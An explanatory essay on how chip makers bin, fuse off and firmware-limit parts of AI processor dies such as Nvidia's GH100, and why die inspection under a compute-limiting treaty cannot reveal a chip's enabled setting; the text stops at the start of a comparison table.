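# Binned, Fused-Off and Firmware-Locked Chips: What Inspecting a Die Cannot Show

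## What does examining a die establish about a chip, and what does it leave open?

Chip makers routinely sell one silicon design as several products with different amounts of computing power. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI processors, did so with two data-centre chips: the H100, its 2022 flagship, and the H20, a slower model it prepared in 2023 to comply with US limits on sales to China. Both begin as the same piece of silicon, the GH100. Its full design has 144 identical processing blocks, and the fastest H100 uses 132 of them, according to NVIDIA (2022). The H20 uses 78, though this number is less certain because Nvidia never disclosed it. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* took it from an entry in the results database of Geekbench, a benchmarking program.

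The other 66 blocks of an H20 are still on the silicon, switched off. Photographs of the circuits in an H100 and an H20 would show the same design, although the H100 is almost seven times as fast by the measure in US export law. This becomes a problem when someone outside the company has to work out from the silicon alone how much computing power a factory is producing.

### From wafer to working chip

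A chip starts as part of a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. A factory, or "fab", builds circuits on the wafer layer by layer, repeating the same pattern across its surface, and then saws the wafer into rectangles called dies. The GH100 die, made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, is large, at 814 square millimetres, and has 80 billion transistors.

The 144 blocks are its compute units, copies of one circuit that does arithmetic. Nvidia calls each one a streaming multiprocessor, or SM. Each SM contains four "tensor cores", which do little besides multiply and add matrices. Training or running an AI model consists mostly of this work, so the tensor cores largely determine how useful the chip is for AI.

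Before a customer can use a die, a packaging plant mounts it on a base that carries power and signals. In most leading AI chips, the plant also places stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the die so that data can reach the compute units quickly. The finished assembly is called the package. Here too, a product can use less than the silicon offers. The GH100 die has memory controllers for six HBM stacks, but the H100 ships with five.

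Engineers test the die on the wafer and again in the package. At some point in this process, the maker writes the die's fuses. Each fuse can change state only once, so together they permanently record settings such as which compute units stay off. Finally, when the chip powers up, it loads firmware, which is software that can impose further limits without permanently changing the die.

Every die of a design has the same printed pattern, but each die has its own settings. NVIDIA describes the plug-in-card version of the H100 as having 114 compute units spread over "7 or 8" of the die's eight clusters. Two cards sold under the same name can therefore have different units switched off.

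### Built capacity, enabled capacity and how to count them

Built capacity is the computing power a die would have if every working unit on it were switched on. Enabled capacity is what remains after fuses and firmware have switched units off or slowed them down. Built capacity can be lower than the design's maximum because dies come out of the fab with faults. The GH100 design has 144 units, for example, but a particular die may have fewer working ones.

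The usual yardstick for either quantity is total processing performance, or TPP. It comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule by the arm of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, summed over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third) in trillions per second. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed printed on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts. Vendors often also quote a doubled speed for "sparse" matrices, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but the Bureau counts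 only the dense rate.

The H100 performs 989 trillion dense operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 989 by the bit length gives 15,824. The H20 performs 148 trillion, which gives 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its 8-bit rate of 296 trillion gives the same result (296 × 8). The table also shows figures for the full die, which are extrapolated by assuming that all 144 units run at the H100's per-unit rate.

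| | Full GH100 die | H100 (fastest version) | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units on | 144 | 132 | 78 |
| Dense 16-bit operations per second, trillions | about 1,080 | 989 | 148 |
| TPP | about 17,260 | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| TPP per enabled unit | 120 | 120 | 30 |

The bottom row shows that switching units off explains only the smaller part of the gap. An H100 has 1.7 times as many units running as an H20, but 6.7 times the TPP. The rest of the gap arises because each of the H20's 78 running units does matrix arithmetic at about a quarter of the rate of an H100 unit. Even a perfect count of running units would therefore lead to a large overestimate of the H20's TPP.

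Nvidia chose the H20's TPP to fall just below a licensing threshold. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China. Below that, the threshold depended on performance density, which is TPP divided by the die area in square millimetres. It was 2,400 for a chip with a density of at least 1.6, and 1,600 for one with a density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), so its threshold was 2,400, which it missed by 32 points. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". They also estimated that one of the new China chips was more than 20% faster than the H100 at running language models. TPP can miss such an advantage because it measures arithmetic but not memory.

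Under the Bureau's technical notes, a chip's rate is the highest value the manufacturer claims for it in its own literature. So the TPP in an export case describes enabled capacity, and the seller supplies the figure. Relying on the seller is tolerable when it is a listed American company with a great deal to lose from lying to its own government, but much less so when it answers to a rival state that is itself under suspicion.

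### What inspectors would look for

Suppose several countries have agreed to limit the computing power available for AI, and one of them declares a fab. That country hands over the design of each chip the fab makes and says what performance each will run at. Inspectors pick dies from the line and compare them with the declared design. No such regime exists, but researchers have drafted parts of it in some detail.

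Comparing a die with its declared design is the best understood part of the inspection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how to do this when the designer, the manufacturer and the users may all be colluding against the inspector. A laboratory takes a random sample of chips, strips them layer by layer, scans each layer with an electron microscope and checks that the layout matches the declared one. A second step checks that the declared circuit corresponds to that layout. Chip companies already use similar methods to investigate failures and fight patent cases. The process is slow, since a modern chip can have up to a hundred layers, and it destroys the sample. Stripping many copies at once, each to a different depth, would be faster but would require more equipment and destroy more chips.

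Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list two kinds of check at the fab. In the first, inspectors use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to confirm that the fab has the manufacturing capacity it claims, has put any agreed security features into its chips, and is not secretly producing or shipping chips. Scher and Thiergart think states could set this up in under a year with political will comparable to the American response to 9/11. In the second, experts evaluate the chip design and confirm that "a small number of randomly selected fabricated chips" implement it. This check is meant to catch backdoors, which are hidden flaws that would let the owner get around the security features. Neither check addresses a die that matches its design but leaves the fab in a faster setting than declared.

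*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most complete treaty text. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants a halt to frontier AI development. Article VI would require monitoring of chip production from fabrication through memory, testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips are installed in declared facilities. It leaves the methods to an unwritten annex. According to the commentary, chips are harder to monitor than missiles because it is difficult to tell from the outside what a chip can do. But according to the notes to the article, which also appear on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, current AI chips stand out from others because of their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplying circuits.

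Those marks would work well enough to separate AI chips from phone chips. An AI chip's bare die does not have its HBM yet, but it already has the HBM controllers and the tensor cores. The marks cannot be used to grade one AI chip against another, because the H20 and the H100 both have them. Neither Article VI nor its notes mention products that share a die.

How much this omission matters depends on how the draft uses a chip's rating. Inspectors would track every new AI chip whatever its speed, so a low rating would not by itself exempt an H20 from tracking. Ratings do affect which clusters must sit in a monitored facility. The threshold is 16 "H100-equivalents", each set at a TPP of 15,824, so by TPP alone an owner could keep 106 H20s together without crossing it. But Scher and colleagues added a second limit, on total memory, to stop people from spreading a training run over many small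 clusters. It equals the memory of 16 H100s, and the H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 gigabytes against 80), so a fourteenth H20 would exceed it. The memory limit also works against weak variants that keep their memory. The draft also allows for caps on yearly chip production without fixing the unit, and a cap in H100-equivalents would depend directly on the declared ratings.

The draft's definitions don't settle whether a chip's TPP means built or enabled capacity. Under one cautious clause, broken and defective AI chips still count as functional until inspectors have certified their destruction. The same logic would count the 66 disabled units of an H20 as functional until someone proved that they cannot work, but the clause covers only whole chips.

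Scher and Thiergart instead use the US export criteria, for simplicity, to define an AI chip. Under the 2023 limits, the H20 does not meet that definition. In a regime that used these criteria, the chip's declared setting would determine whether inspectors tracked it at all.

Baker and colleagues come closest to the problem, since they consider a designer who gives false performance figures. They suggest that an inspector could estimate the new chip's performance by running it against known devices, or could scan the die, work out from the circuits how many operations it performs per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed separately, perhaps from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Both methods are sensible, but they would give different answers for a die with units switched off. Running the chip measures its enabled capacity at the time of the test, with the firmware then installed,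 while counting circuits gives an upper limit on its built capacity. In the appendix describing these checks, they treat a chip's speed as a single figure, but a GH100 has at least two, which differ by a factor of seven.

### The ceiling and the setting

A good set of die images is strong evidence of how many compute units the fab printed, what kind they are, how many memory stacks the die could serve, and whether there are circuits that the declaration left out. With a figure for the clock speed, which no image shows, an inspector can also calculate the maximum TPP of any product made from the die. At the H100's clock, that maximum is about 17,260 for this die. A state that declared a design with 78 units and then printed 144 would fail the test on the first sample.

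The images do not show how far below the design's maximum the maker has set the product. Suppose a state truthfully declares a design with 144 units and says it will sell the chip with 78 of them enabled, at a quarter of the normal matrix rate, but then enables 132 at full rate. Every die that the laboratory strips will match the declared layout, because only the declared setting was false and the comparison does not test the setting. The dies would also match if the state applied the declared limit in a form that it could later lift.

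Inspecting the fuses as well is technically difficult and may not reveal the chip's final setting. If the maker writes the fuses after packaging, a die taken from the wafer does not have that setting yet. Firmware comes later still, because the chip loads it only when it runs.

Sampling also works differently for layout and settings. All dies of a design are printed from the same pattern, so a few stripped dies are decent evidence about the layout of thousands. The maker configures each die separately. An inspector who managed to read the settings on a random sample would learn how the maker had configured that batch up to the time of sampling, but a firmware limit can change after the chips ship.

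An inspector can always ignore the setting and count every GH100 die at its maximum computing power. This prevents a maker from lowering its count with a false declaration, but it also attributes to an honest maker of H20s more than seven times the computing power that its customers can use.

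## Why do manufacturers sell one die as several products?

An H20 has 66 of its die's units switched off, and whether it is unfair to count the chip at the die's maximum depends partly on why they are off. Chip companies disable units for two reasons. Some units come out of the fab faulty, and disabling them saves a die that would otherwise be scrapped. Others work, but the company disables them so that it can sell a cheaper or slower product without designing a second chip. Faulty units never provided any computing power, but the power of working units is still on the die, and whether anyone can recover it depends on how the maker disabled them.

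Photographs of the circuits often can't show which case applies, because many faults are invisible. ITRS's *Yield Enhancement* (2009), a chapter of the semiconductor industry's shared technology roadmap, predicted that such faults would become more common as circuits grew more complex. But faults occur at roughly known rates, so an inspector can at least estimate how many disabled units random faults could explain.

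### Sorting the dies

Before the manufacturer saws the wafer into dies, a test machine lowers fine needles onto each die's contacts, powers it up and runs test patterns to record which circuits work. A speck of dust in the wrong place can break a wire or join two that should be separate, and a simple chip with such a defect is usually scrapped. If the chip is built from many copies of one circuit, the manufacturer can instead disable a faulty copy and sell the chip as a different product. Willison's *100x Defect Tolerance* gives an early example from 2006, when Intel sold a two-core processor as the Core Duo and, when one core was faulty, disabled it and sold the chip as a Core Solo. Sorting dies into products by their test results is called binning.

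Designers of large dies plan for this by including more units than they advertise for any product. The fastest H100 has 12 spare units, and the plug-in card version has 30. NVIDIA also builds 60 megabytes of cache (fast on-chip memory) into the die but sells the H100 with 50.

Engineers also sort dies by speed and leakage. Slight variations in manufacturing make the transistors on some dies switch faster than on others, and fast transistors tend to leak more current when off, which wastes power as heat. Engineers therefore test what clock speed each die can reach, and at what voltage and power. A die that misses the flagship's targets may meet those of a lesser product. The H100 card runs on 350 watts, half the flagship's power, and NVIDIA's preliminary specifications imply that each of its units is about 7% slower than the flagship's.

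Nvidia is open about having commercial reasons to sell one die as several products. It puts its GB202 die, which has 192 compute units, into three workstation cards "configured to serve different usage models and market segments". In the same document, Nvidia says that the top cards use the full GB202 but lists 752 texture units (graphics circuits) for them. At four texture units per compute unit, that is only 188 compute units, so even a product that its maker describes as the full chip can have a few units off.

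### How many faults to expect

The simplest estimate of how many dies escape damage is the Poisson model, which IEEE's *Integrated circuit yield* gives as:

Y = e^(−D₀A)

Y is the yield, here the share of dies with no defects. D₀ is the average number of defects per square centimetre, A is the die's area, and their product is the expected number of defects per die. The model assumes that defects land independently and evenly across the wafer.

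This example uses a D₀ of 0.1 defects per square centimetre. *100x Defect Tolerance*, the Cerebras article Willison was commenting on, cites this as the reported rate for TSMC's 5-nanometre process, whose family includes the H100's process. Cerebras uses the figure to promote its rival wafer-sized AI processor, so the figure is best treated as illustrative. The H100's die covers 8.14 square centimetres, which gives 0.81 expected defects and a yield of e^(−0.81), or about 44%.

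A company that could sell only flawless dies would throw away more than half of each wafer. With 12 spare units it throws away almost nothing. The Poisson probability of exactly k defects, when the expected number is m, is:

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k ÷ k!

Adding this up for 13 or more defects gives a probability of about 5 in a trillion. The chance of 13 bad *units* is even lower if each defect damages at most one unit, because two defects can hit the same one.

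Real defects cluster more than the Poisson model assumes, because a scratch or a faulty machine damages one part of the wafer and leaves the rest intact. *Economics*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, gives the example of a wafer of 22 chips, of which 12 survive when the defects are scattered and 17 when they are clustered. The Poisson model therefore predicts too few flawless dies and too few badly damaged ones. The badly damaged dies matter more here because a maker would have an honest reason to sell them as much weaker products.

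The usual correction is the negative binomial model, whose yield formula Semiconductor Digest gives as:

Y = (1 + D₀A/α)^(−α)

The new term, α, is the cluster parameter. The smaller it is, the more the defects bunch together. At α = 2, the chance of 13 or more defects is p^13 × (1 + 13(1 − p)), where p = m ÷ (m + 2). With m at 0.81, this is about 1 in a million. ITRS used α = 2 for planning but described it as allowing only "slight non-uniformity". A fair test of the argument needs stronger clustering, so the last column of the table uses α = 0.5.

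| Defects on an H100-sized die, at 0.1 per cm² | No clustering (Poisson) | Slight clustering (α = 2) | Strong clustering (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 51% | 62% |
| 13 or more | 5 in a trillion | 1 in a million | 5 in 10,000 |
| 66 or more | effectively zero | effectively zero | 2 in a quadrillion |

A wafer holds about 72 such dies. With slight clustering, a maker would therefore find roughly one die per 14,000 wafers with too many defects for the fastest H100, and with strong clustering about one per 29 wafers. Both rates are far too low to supply a product line, let alone one with 66 units turned off. The average die would have 66 defects only if the defect rate were about 8 per square centimetre, some 80 times the illustrative rate.

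So if H20s come from an ordinary run of such dies, about 65 of the 66 disabled units on a typical chip had no defect when the die left the fab. This figure describes the product line as a whole, and an individual H20 could have many defective units.

### Where the estimate could go wrong

The calculation assumes that a defect disables at most one compute unit, which may understate the damage. The units sit in eight clusters of 18, and a fault in circuitry that a whole cluster shares could disable all 18. If, unrealistically, every defect did this, a die would need defects in at least four clusters to lose 66 units. About 1% of dies have four or more defects under a Poisson model, 3% if defects are slightly clustered and 6% if they are strongly clustered. Even under this extreme assumption, defects could not account for a high-volume product, though they might account for a low-volume one.

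Other defects hit the cache, the memory controllers or the links to other chips instead of the compute units. If the die has no spare for the damaged part, it is probably unusable. These defects mean that fewer dies qualify as H100s than the table suggests, but they give the maker no reason to switch off dozens of good compute units on a die that still works.

The 12 spares are also less flexible than their number implies. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) inferred that the 132 units of one H100 are arranged in two groups of 18, five of 16, one of 8, and four stray pairs. It suggests that the group of 8 may be there to accommodate dies whose faults fall mostly in one cluster. The maker can fit dies with different faults to a common layout like this, so that the arrangement is the same for software on each. But if every H100 has to fit that layout,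 a die with six dead units in each of two clusters would fail, even though 132 of its units work.

The card version of the H100 can be made from dies with more defects. The card tested in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling* (2026) had only seven clusters in use. Nvidia may have switched off the eighth completely, which would let it sell a die with one dead cluster. The card still has 114 units running, 36 more than an H20.

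Speed and power are harder to dismiss as reasons, because the formulas above do not cover them. ITRS separated random defects from systematic losses, such as those that arise when a process drifts or a layout is hard to print. For processors in volume production, it assumed that 83% of dies would survive random defects and 90% would survive systematic losses. It also said that no general formula for systematic losses was known. Some dies may draw too much power even though every unit works, and switching some units off is then a reasonable remedy. An outsider cannot tell how common this is without the maker's test records. It seems unlikely to explain the H20, though, because Nvidia's own card runs 114 units of the same die on half the flagship's power.

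The biggest uncertainty is the defect rate. ITRS noted that yields fall at first with each new technology generation, and a fab still learning its process could easily have a far higher defect rate than TSMC. At 1 defect per square centimetre, ten times the illustrative rate, only about 3 dies in 10,000 would have no defects under the Poisson model. Between 7% (Poisson) and 20% (α = 2) of dies would have more than 12 defects, enough to supply a genuine salvage product. Dies with 66 or more defects would still be rare, at about 7 in a million with slight clustering and 1 in 200 with strong clustering.

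For a mature process, I would put little weight on the claim that a mass-market chip has nearly half its units disabled because they were defective. For a new process in a country under inspection, the claim is worth considering, but the inspector would need a defect rate to judge it, and a manufacturer hiding working units would have a strong incentive to exaggerate that rate.

### Disabling circuits that work

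A manufacturer may pay to make a fast chip slower so that it can charge different customers different prices. Deneckere and McAfee (1996) showed in *Damaged Goods* that companies in many industries deliberately degrade products for this reason. One of their examples was an IBM laser printer from 1990. The cheaper model was the same machine at half the speed, and the only difference was a few extra chips that IBM had added to slow it down, according to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017).

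A made-up example shows how selling a chip with some circuits turned off can raise profit. A processor costs $10 to make, and the possible buyers are ten engineers, who would each pay up to $100 for it, and ten office workers, who would each pay up to $50. If the company sells only this chip, its best price is $100, which only the engineers will pay, for a profit of $900. At $50 everyone would buy, but the profit would be $800. Now the company also offers the chip with its mathematics circuits off. This version is worth $40 to an office worker and, because engineers need the mathematics, only $45 to an engineer. The company can charge $40 for it and $95 for the full chip. Engineers have no reason to switch to the cheaper version, since either chip is worth $5 more to them than its price. Profit rises to $1,150, the engineers pay $5 less than before, and the office workers get a processor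 at a price they will accept. Deneckere and McAfee found that selling a damaged product can leave the seller better off and no buyer worse off.

It does not always pay. Suppose instead that the weaker chip is worth 80% of the full one to everybody, so $80 to an engineer. At a price of $40 it is now such a bargain that the company has to cut the full chip to $60 to keep the engineers buying it, and profit falls to $800. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, gave the exact condition. Let v be what a customer would pay for the full product, λ(v) what the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and c the cost of making either. Selling both is profitable if

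(λ(v) − c) ÷ (v − c)

falls as v rises, around the price the company would charge if it sold only the full product. In other words, the damage has to hurt the customers with the most to spend more than it hurts the others. This is why a maker would choose carefully *what* to disable, and would not just slow everything down evenly.

Intel's 486SX of 1991 fits the theory well. Tredennick (1991), in the trade newsletter Microprocessor Report, counted three Intel products made from essentially the same die. The full 486DX cost $588. The 486SX, with its floating-point unit (the circuits for arithmetic with fractions) disabled, cost $258. A customer who later wanted a working floating-point unit could buy the 487SX upgrade, a complete working chip, for $799.

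The better evidence suggests that Intel created the 486SX for pricing reasons, not to salvage defective 486DX chips. Molecular Expressions' *Intel 486SX Microprocessor*, a page from a microscopy site at Florida State University, says that the first 486SX chips were 486DX chips that had failed their tests. But in the comments under OS/2 Museum's *Lies, Damn Lies, and Wikipedia*, a man who identifies himself as Intel's product engineer for the first two versions says that yields were "excellent" and that the motive was price. He says Intel disabled the floating-point unit with a bond wire, a connection made during packaging, and never tested the unit. This is one person's recollection, decades later, but it fits the dates in the article. The 486DX was shipping in volume by late 1989, and the 486SX arrived only in mid-1991, after the period when defective dies should have been most plentiful.

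The engineer adds that Intel later removed the unit from the design. Unused circuits take up wafer space, but removing them requires engineering time for a second design and a new set of the masks that print it. A product that sells in large numbers will eventually justify the second design. An inspector who finds a weak chip still using an enormous die after years of high-volume production might reasonably ask why, but an honest company could have an ordinary reason, such as wanting to move dies between products as demand shifts.

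The H20 is another deliberately reduced product, but export law rather than pricing determined how much Nvidia reduced it. Nvidia could not freely sell the H100 in China, so it did not need to worry that customers there would buy a better H20 instead.

A single product can also contain both partly failed dies and good dies with parts disabled. Another commenter at OS/2 Museum believed that current industry practice is to fill orders for the weaker model with partly failed chips first, then disable parts of good ones when those run out. Two chips with the same name and the same number of units off may then have very different built capacities. If the maker skipped the test, as Intel apparently did with the 486SX, even the maker does not know which kind of die a given chip contains.

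## How are parts of a finished die switched off?

To switch off a compute unit, a maker needs a record that the unit should be off and a circuit that acts on the record. The record can be a burnt link on the die, a wire missing from the package or a line in a file that the chip loads at start-up. Because all of these can have the same effect on the unit, two chips with 66 units off may perform identically but differ greatly in how hard it would be to get those units back.

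Nvidia calls the practice "floorsweeping". Its patent application *Defective Chip Processing Method* (2022) uses the word only for parts with defects, but the same mechanism can switch off working parts.

### One unit, from test to start-up

*Integrated circuit configuration system and method* (Van Dyke, Montrym and colleagues, 2014), a patent that Nvidia filed in 2003, gives the most detailed public description of how parts of a die are switched off. A patent covers what a company might build, so Nvidia's H100 may differ in the details.

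Suppose a die has four identical units and one is faulty. If the test patterns give wrong answers and it isn't clear which unit is causing them, the test machine turns the units off one at a time and repeats the test. When the errors stop, the unit that is off is the faulty one. The machine then checks whether the other units can take over its work.

The test program also defines each product, including how many units may be off. At this point the machine may disable working circuits too. Suppose the cheaper product should have one fewer unit of each of two kinds, and the die has a fault in only one kind. The machine can then switch off a good unit of the other kind, so that the chip doesn't perform better than the product it is sold as.

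Next, the machine records the result, in the simplest case by blowing one fuse for each disabled unit. When the chip powers up, a controller copies these settings into a register, a small on-chip memory with one bit for each unit. The controller then sends a disable signal to the faulty unit and sets the distributor, the circuit that assigns work, to skip it. It also sets the circuit that collects results to ignore the faulty unit, which may output wrong data. The other three units do all the work.

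The controller can make a unit useless just by sending it no work. It can also cut the unit's power or stop its clock, the regular pulse that times its circuits. Floorsweeping doesn't always cut the power. According to *Defective Chip Processing Method*, the disabled part still receives voltage and leaks as much current as it would in a fully enabled chip.

Thor, an Nvidia processor for robots and cars, can cut power to whole clusters of units, according to an answer on Nvidia's developer forum to the question *Does GPC/TPC support Power Gating Switch in the GPU?* The user who asked had changed a software setting to go from three clusters to one and had saved only about 0.2 watts, though according to the answer the difference should be larger when the chip has work to do. The change blew no fuses, and the user could reverse it by changing the setting again.

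Software usually can't detect the disabled units. Bakita and Anderson, in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs*, compared the dies of two Nvidia GTX 1060 3 GB graphics cards. Each had nine of its ten units running, but the disabled unit was in a different place. The hardware had renumbered the remaining units from 0 to 8, so a program on either card would find no sign of a tenth. A 2023 Nvidia patent application, *Mapping Logical and Physical Processors and Logical and Physical Memory*, describes tables that match the processors a program uses to working ones on the die and bypass the faulty ones.

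A tester writes the same bit whether it is disabling a faulty unit or disabling a good one to fill an order, so reading the bit doesn't show why the unit is off.

### What happens to the disabled transistors

Usually nothing. The fuse is a separate element elsewhere on the die, and blowing it changes only a setting that the controller reads.

It is also tiny. *A compact eFUSE programmable array memory for SOI CMOS* (2007), a conference paper from IBM, reported a fuse cell of 6.2 square micrometres that took 20 microseconds to program. One such cell for each of the GH100's 144 units would occupy about a millionth of the die, excluding the supporting circuits, and a tester could blow all of them in under 3 milliseconds. The disabled units take up far more silicon, all of which remains on the die. AleksandarK, in *NVIDIA GB202 "Blackwell" Die Exposed, Shows the Massive 24,576 CUDA Core Configuration*,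 described photographs of the die in Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card. The die has 128 megabytes of cache, of which the card uses 96.

A few methods do more damage. Van Dyke and colleagues mention cutting the communication lines to a faulty unit. This also leaves the transistors intact, but changing a setting would not reconnect the unit.

A unit can also be removed altogether. The designer can leave it out of the layout, as Intel eventually did with the 486SX, so that the masks never print it. For dies that already exist, *Defective Chip Processing Method* proposes sawing or lasering off the faulty side, polishing the cut edge and perhaps sealing it. The design would need empty lanes, about 50 micrometres wide in one version, so that the cut doesn't crack the good side. Every die made from those masks would have to carry the lanes, even if it had no defects. Nvidia's stated motive was to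 stop the leakage current, but the method would also help inspectors, because the removal would be permanent and anyone could confirm it by measuring the die.

### Laser fuses

A laser fuse is a metal link that a laser evaporates. The fab or a test house cuts the link after wafer testing and before packaging, while the beam can still reach the die. The cut is permanent, and the hole is fairly easy to find.

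Laser fuses are also bulky. The links can't be smaller than the laser's wavelength, about one micrometre. *Product specific sub-micron E-fuse reliability and design qualification* (2003) adds that designers have to keep other fuses clear of a misaligned beam and usually provide a cavity to catch the debris.

### Electrical fuses and antifuses

An electrical fuse, or eFuse, needs only a pulse of current, so a maker can blow it after packaging. *Electrically Programmable Fuse (eFUSE) Using Electromigration in Silicides* (Kothandaraman, Iyer and Iyer, 2002) describes an early version, a strip of silicon about 1.2 micrometres long, coated with a compound of cobalt and silicon that conducts well. A 200-microsecond pulse with a peak current of 10 milliamps heated the strip to an estimated 850 °C and moved the cobalt towards one end. This raised the resistance from about 120 ohms to a few million,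 so a simple circuit can read the fuse as a 0 or a 1.

The same resistance keeps reading a blown fuse from altering it, because too little current passes through to push the cobalt back. An electron microscope shows the cobalt depleted at one end and piled up at the other, although finding and reading thousands of such fuses on a modern die is a separate problem.

Gibb (2015) explained in *A Look at Metal eFuses* that chip makers used to build eFuses from the silicon layer that also formed the transistors' gates. That layer was no longer available when they switched to metal gates, so Intel and TSMC began using metal fuses.

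Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as an insulator, a thin film between two conductors, and a high voltage creates a conducting path through it. The change is as permanent as in a fuse, but it leaves a smaller mark, a spot in the film instead of a broken or depleted link.

Access to the programming circuit determines who can write either kind. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes a typical sequence for Caliptra, an open design for a security block in data-centre chips. Every fuse bit starts at zero. A tester programs some fuses during wafer testing and most of the others in a later manufacturing stage, and can then lock groups of them against further writing. The chip then moves into a production state and can't return to an earlier state. Some fuses stay writable even then, including those that cancel old keys.

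A company other than the chipmaker can blow the fuses. *System and method for configuring information handling system integrated circuits* (2007), a patent application, describes chips that leave their maker with every feature enabled. The computer manufacturer then blows fuses to match each order. If a country used this arrangement for AI chips, an inspector would have to follow the dies to the other company's factory to learn whether anyone had switched off any features.

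### Connections left out

A maker can also set a limit when it mounts the die, by wiring certain contacts to a fixed voltage in the package. The chip reads these contacts at start-up. Van Dyke and colleagues list such connections as an alternative to fuses, and the engineer quoted earlier remembered a bond wire of this sort from the 486SX. A small resistor on the circuit board can do the same job.

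How hard this is to undo depends on where the connection is. A technician with a soldering iron can move a resistor. Changing a wire inside the package requires opening it without breaking the die, which is possible for one chip but unattractive for ten thousand. The H100's missing sixth memory stack is a stricter limit of the same type, because no setting can add memory that the packaging plant never installed.

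### Firmware and licence keys

A firmware lock doesn't change the die. Nvidia's GPUs contain a small processor that runs firmware files supplied with the driver, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*. Such firmware can leave units idle, lower the clock or block certain requests. A single file can serve every GPU of an architecture, and sometimes several architectures, so to slow down just one product, the firmware would have to read something that identifies the chip, such as a fused product number.

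Signing stops customers from editing out the limit. The maker signs each file with a secret key. The chip checks the signature with the matching public key, and in Caliptra the fuses hold a fingerprint of that key. If a customer alters the file, the signature is no longer valid and the chip rejects the file.

The maker, however, can sign a file without the limit at any time and send it to chips already in a data centre. So signing is a reasonable protection against customers who want a faster chip than they paid for, but it doesn't protect an inspector against a maker who takes part in the deception.

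A customer could also get around a limit by reinstalling an earlier firmware version that lacked it, because that version's signature is still valid. Makers prevent this by storing a minimum version number in fuses. NVIDIA calls its version of this number a ratchet level, and says that it burns the fuses on its production line and that software can't program them. A chip that has already shipped therefore presumably keeps its old level and can still load older firmware.

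Licence keys let a chip maker sell the removal of a limit. In the scheme that Van Dyke and colleagues describe, a customer pays for permission to use more of the chip and sends a request to a remote server, which checks the payment and returns a code. The chip decodes the code, compares it with a list of authorised settings and switches on the extra units.

Intel sold something similar, under the name On Demand, for its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Some features were inactive on delivery, and Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* gives instructions for activating and transferring them. Intel seems to have abandoned the program, which apparently failed commercially although the technique worked. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that On Demand is absent from Xeon 6, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software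 Defined Silicon initiative* reports that the program's public code repository was archived in November 2025.

### A permanent record is not a permanent limit

"Fused off" means only that the record of what is switched off is permanent, though people often use the term as if it settled whether a unit can come back. Whether it can depends just as much on whether any other setting can overrule the record, and on whether a chip with no fuses blown starts with everything on or everything off.

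Fuse settings can be overruled because the rest of the chip normally reads a copy of them in a register, and a designer can let something else change that copy. Older Nvidia chips seem to have restricted such changes. envytools' *PFUSE*, documentation by outside programmers, lists a disable mask for groups of compute units among the factory settings that software can't override. However, it covers GPUs from before 2010, so it is little evidence of how an H20 works.

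Other Nvidia chips have been more flexible, at least until they leave the factory. Tegra processors have a mode that bypasses the fuses, but it works only until one particular fuse is blown, according to the community wiki Switchbrew.

Van Dyke and colleagues also describe a chip with several masks (lists of which units are on), ranked by priority. The mask for manufacturing defects can outrank the mask for performance, so a broken unit stays off even if the performance mask lists it as on. Healthy units that the maker disabled to create a cheaper product can be turned on later. In one example, a chip ships with two good units on and two good units off, and if an active unit fails years later, the chip turns on one of the spares. This would be a sensible repair feature, but it is also close to what a state would want if it planned to sell weak chips now and strengthen them later, since the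 broken units would stay off and the good ones would remain available. The patent isn't evidence that Nvidia ever sold such a chip.

Blowing a fuse is permanent, but whether it switches a unit on or off depends on the unit's default state. Suppose two chips of different designs each have 144 units, are sold with 78 on, and perform the same at sale. In a default-on design, a blown fuse switches a unit off, so the maker has blown 66 fuses. Anyone who can still reach the programming circuit can switch off more units but can't switch any back on. In a default-off design, a blown fuse switches a unit on, so the maker has blown 78 fuses. Someone with the same access could blow the remaining 66 and switch on the rest of the units.

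Before the fuses are blown, the default-on design is riskier. If someone diverts a default-on die from the production line, all its working units run, whereas a diverted default-off die does nothing until someone programs it. A regime that relied on default-on fuses would have to account for every die until it was programmed. With a default-off design, it would have to prevent anyone from programming the chip afterwards. According to envytools, a maker can block further programming by blowing the power supply or data lines of the circuit that writes the fuses.

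Even someone who could read every fuse bit would need to know what the bits mean. A zero means an untouched fuse in Caliptra, but a blown one in the memory chips covered by Microchip's *Security Fuses*. The term "disable mask" suggests that units in Nvidia's older GPUs were on by default, but a register's name is weak evidence. The circuits between the fuse and the unit are reliable evidence. They are part of the printed layout, so an inspector with the full design could in principle trace them, including any second fuse that cancels the first.

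The table compares the mechanisms, with removal from the design as the limiting case.

| Mechanism | Is the record permanent? | When someone sets it | Physical trace |
|---|---|---|---|
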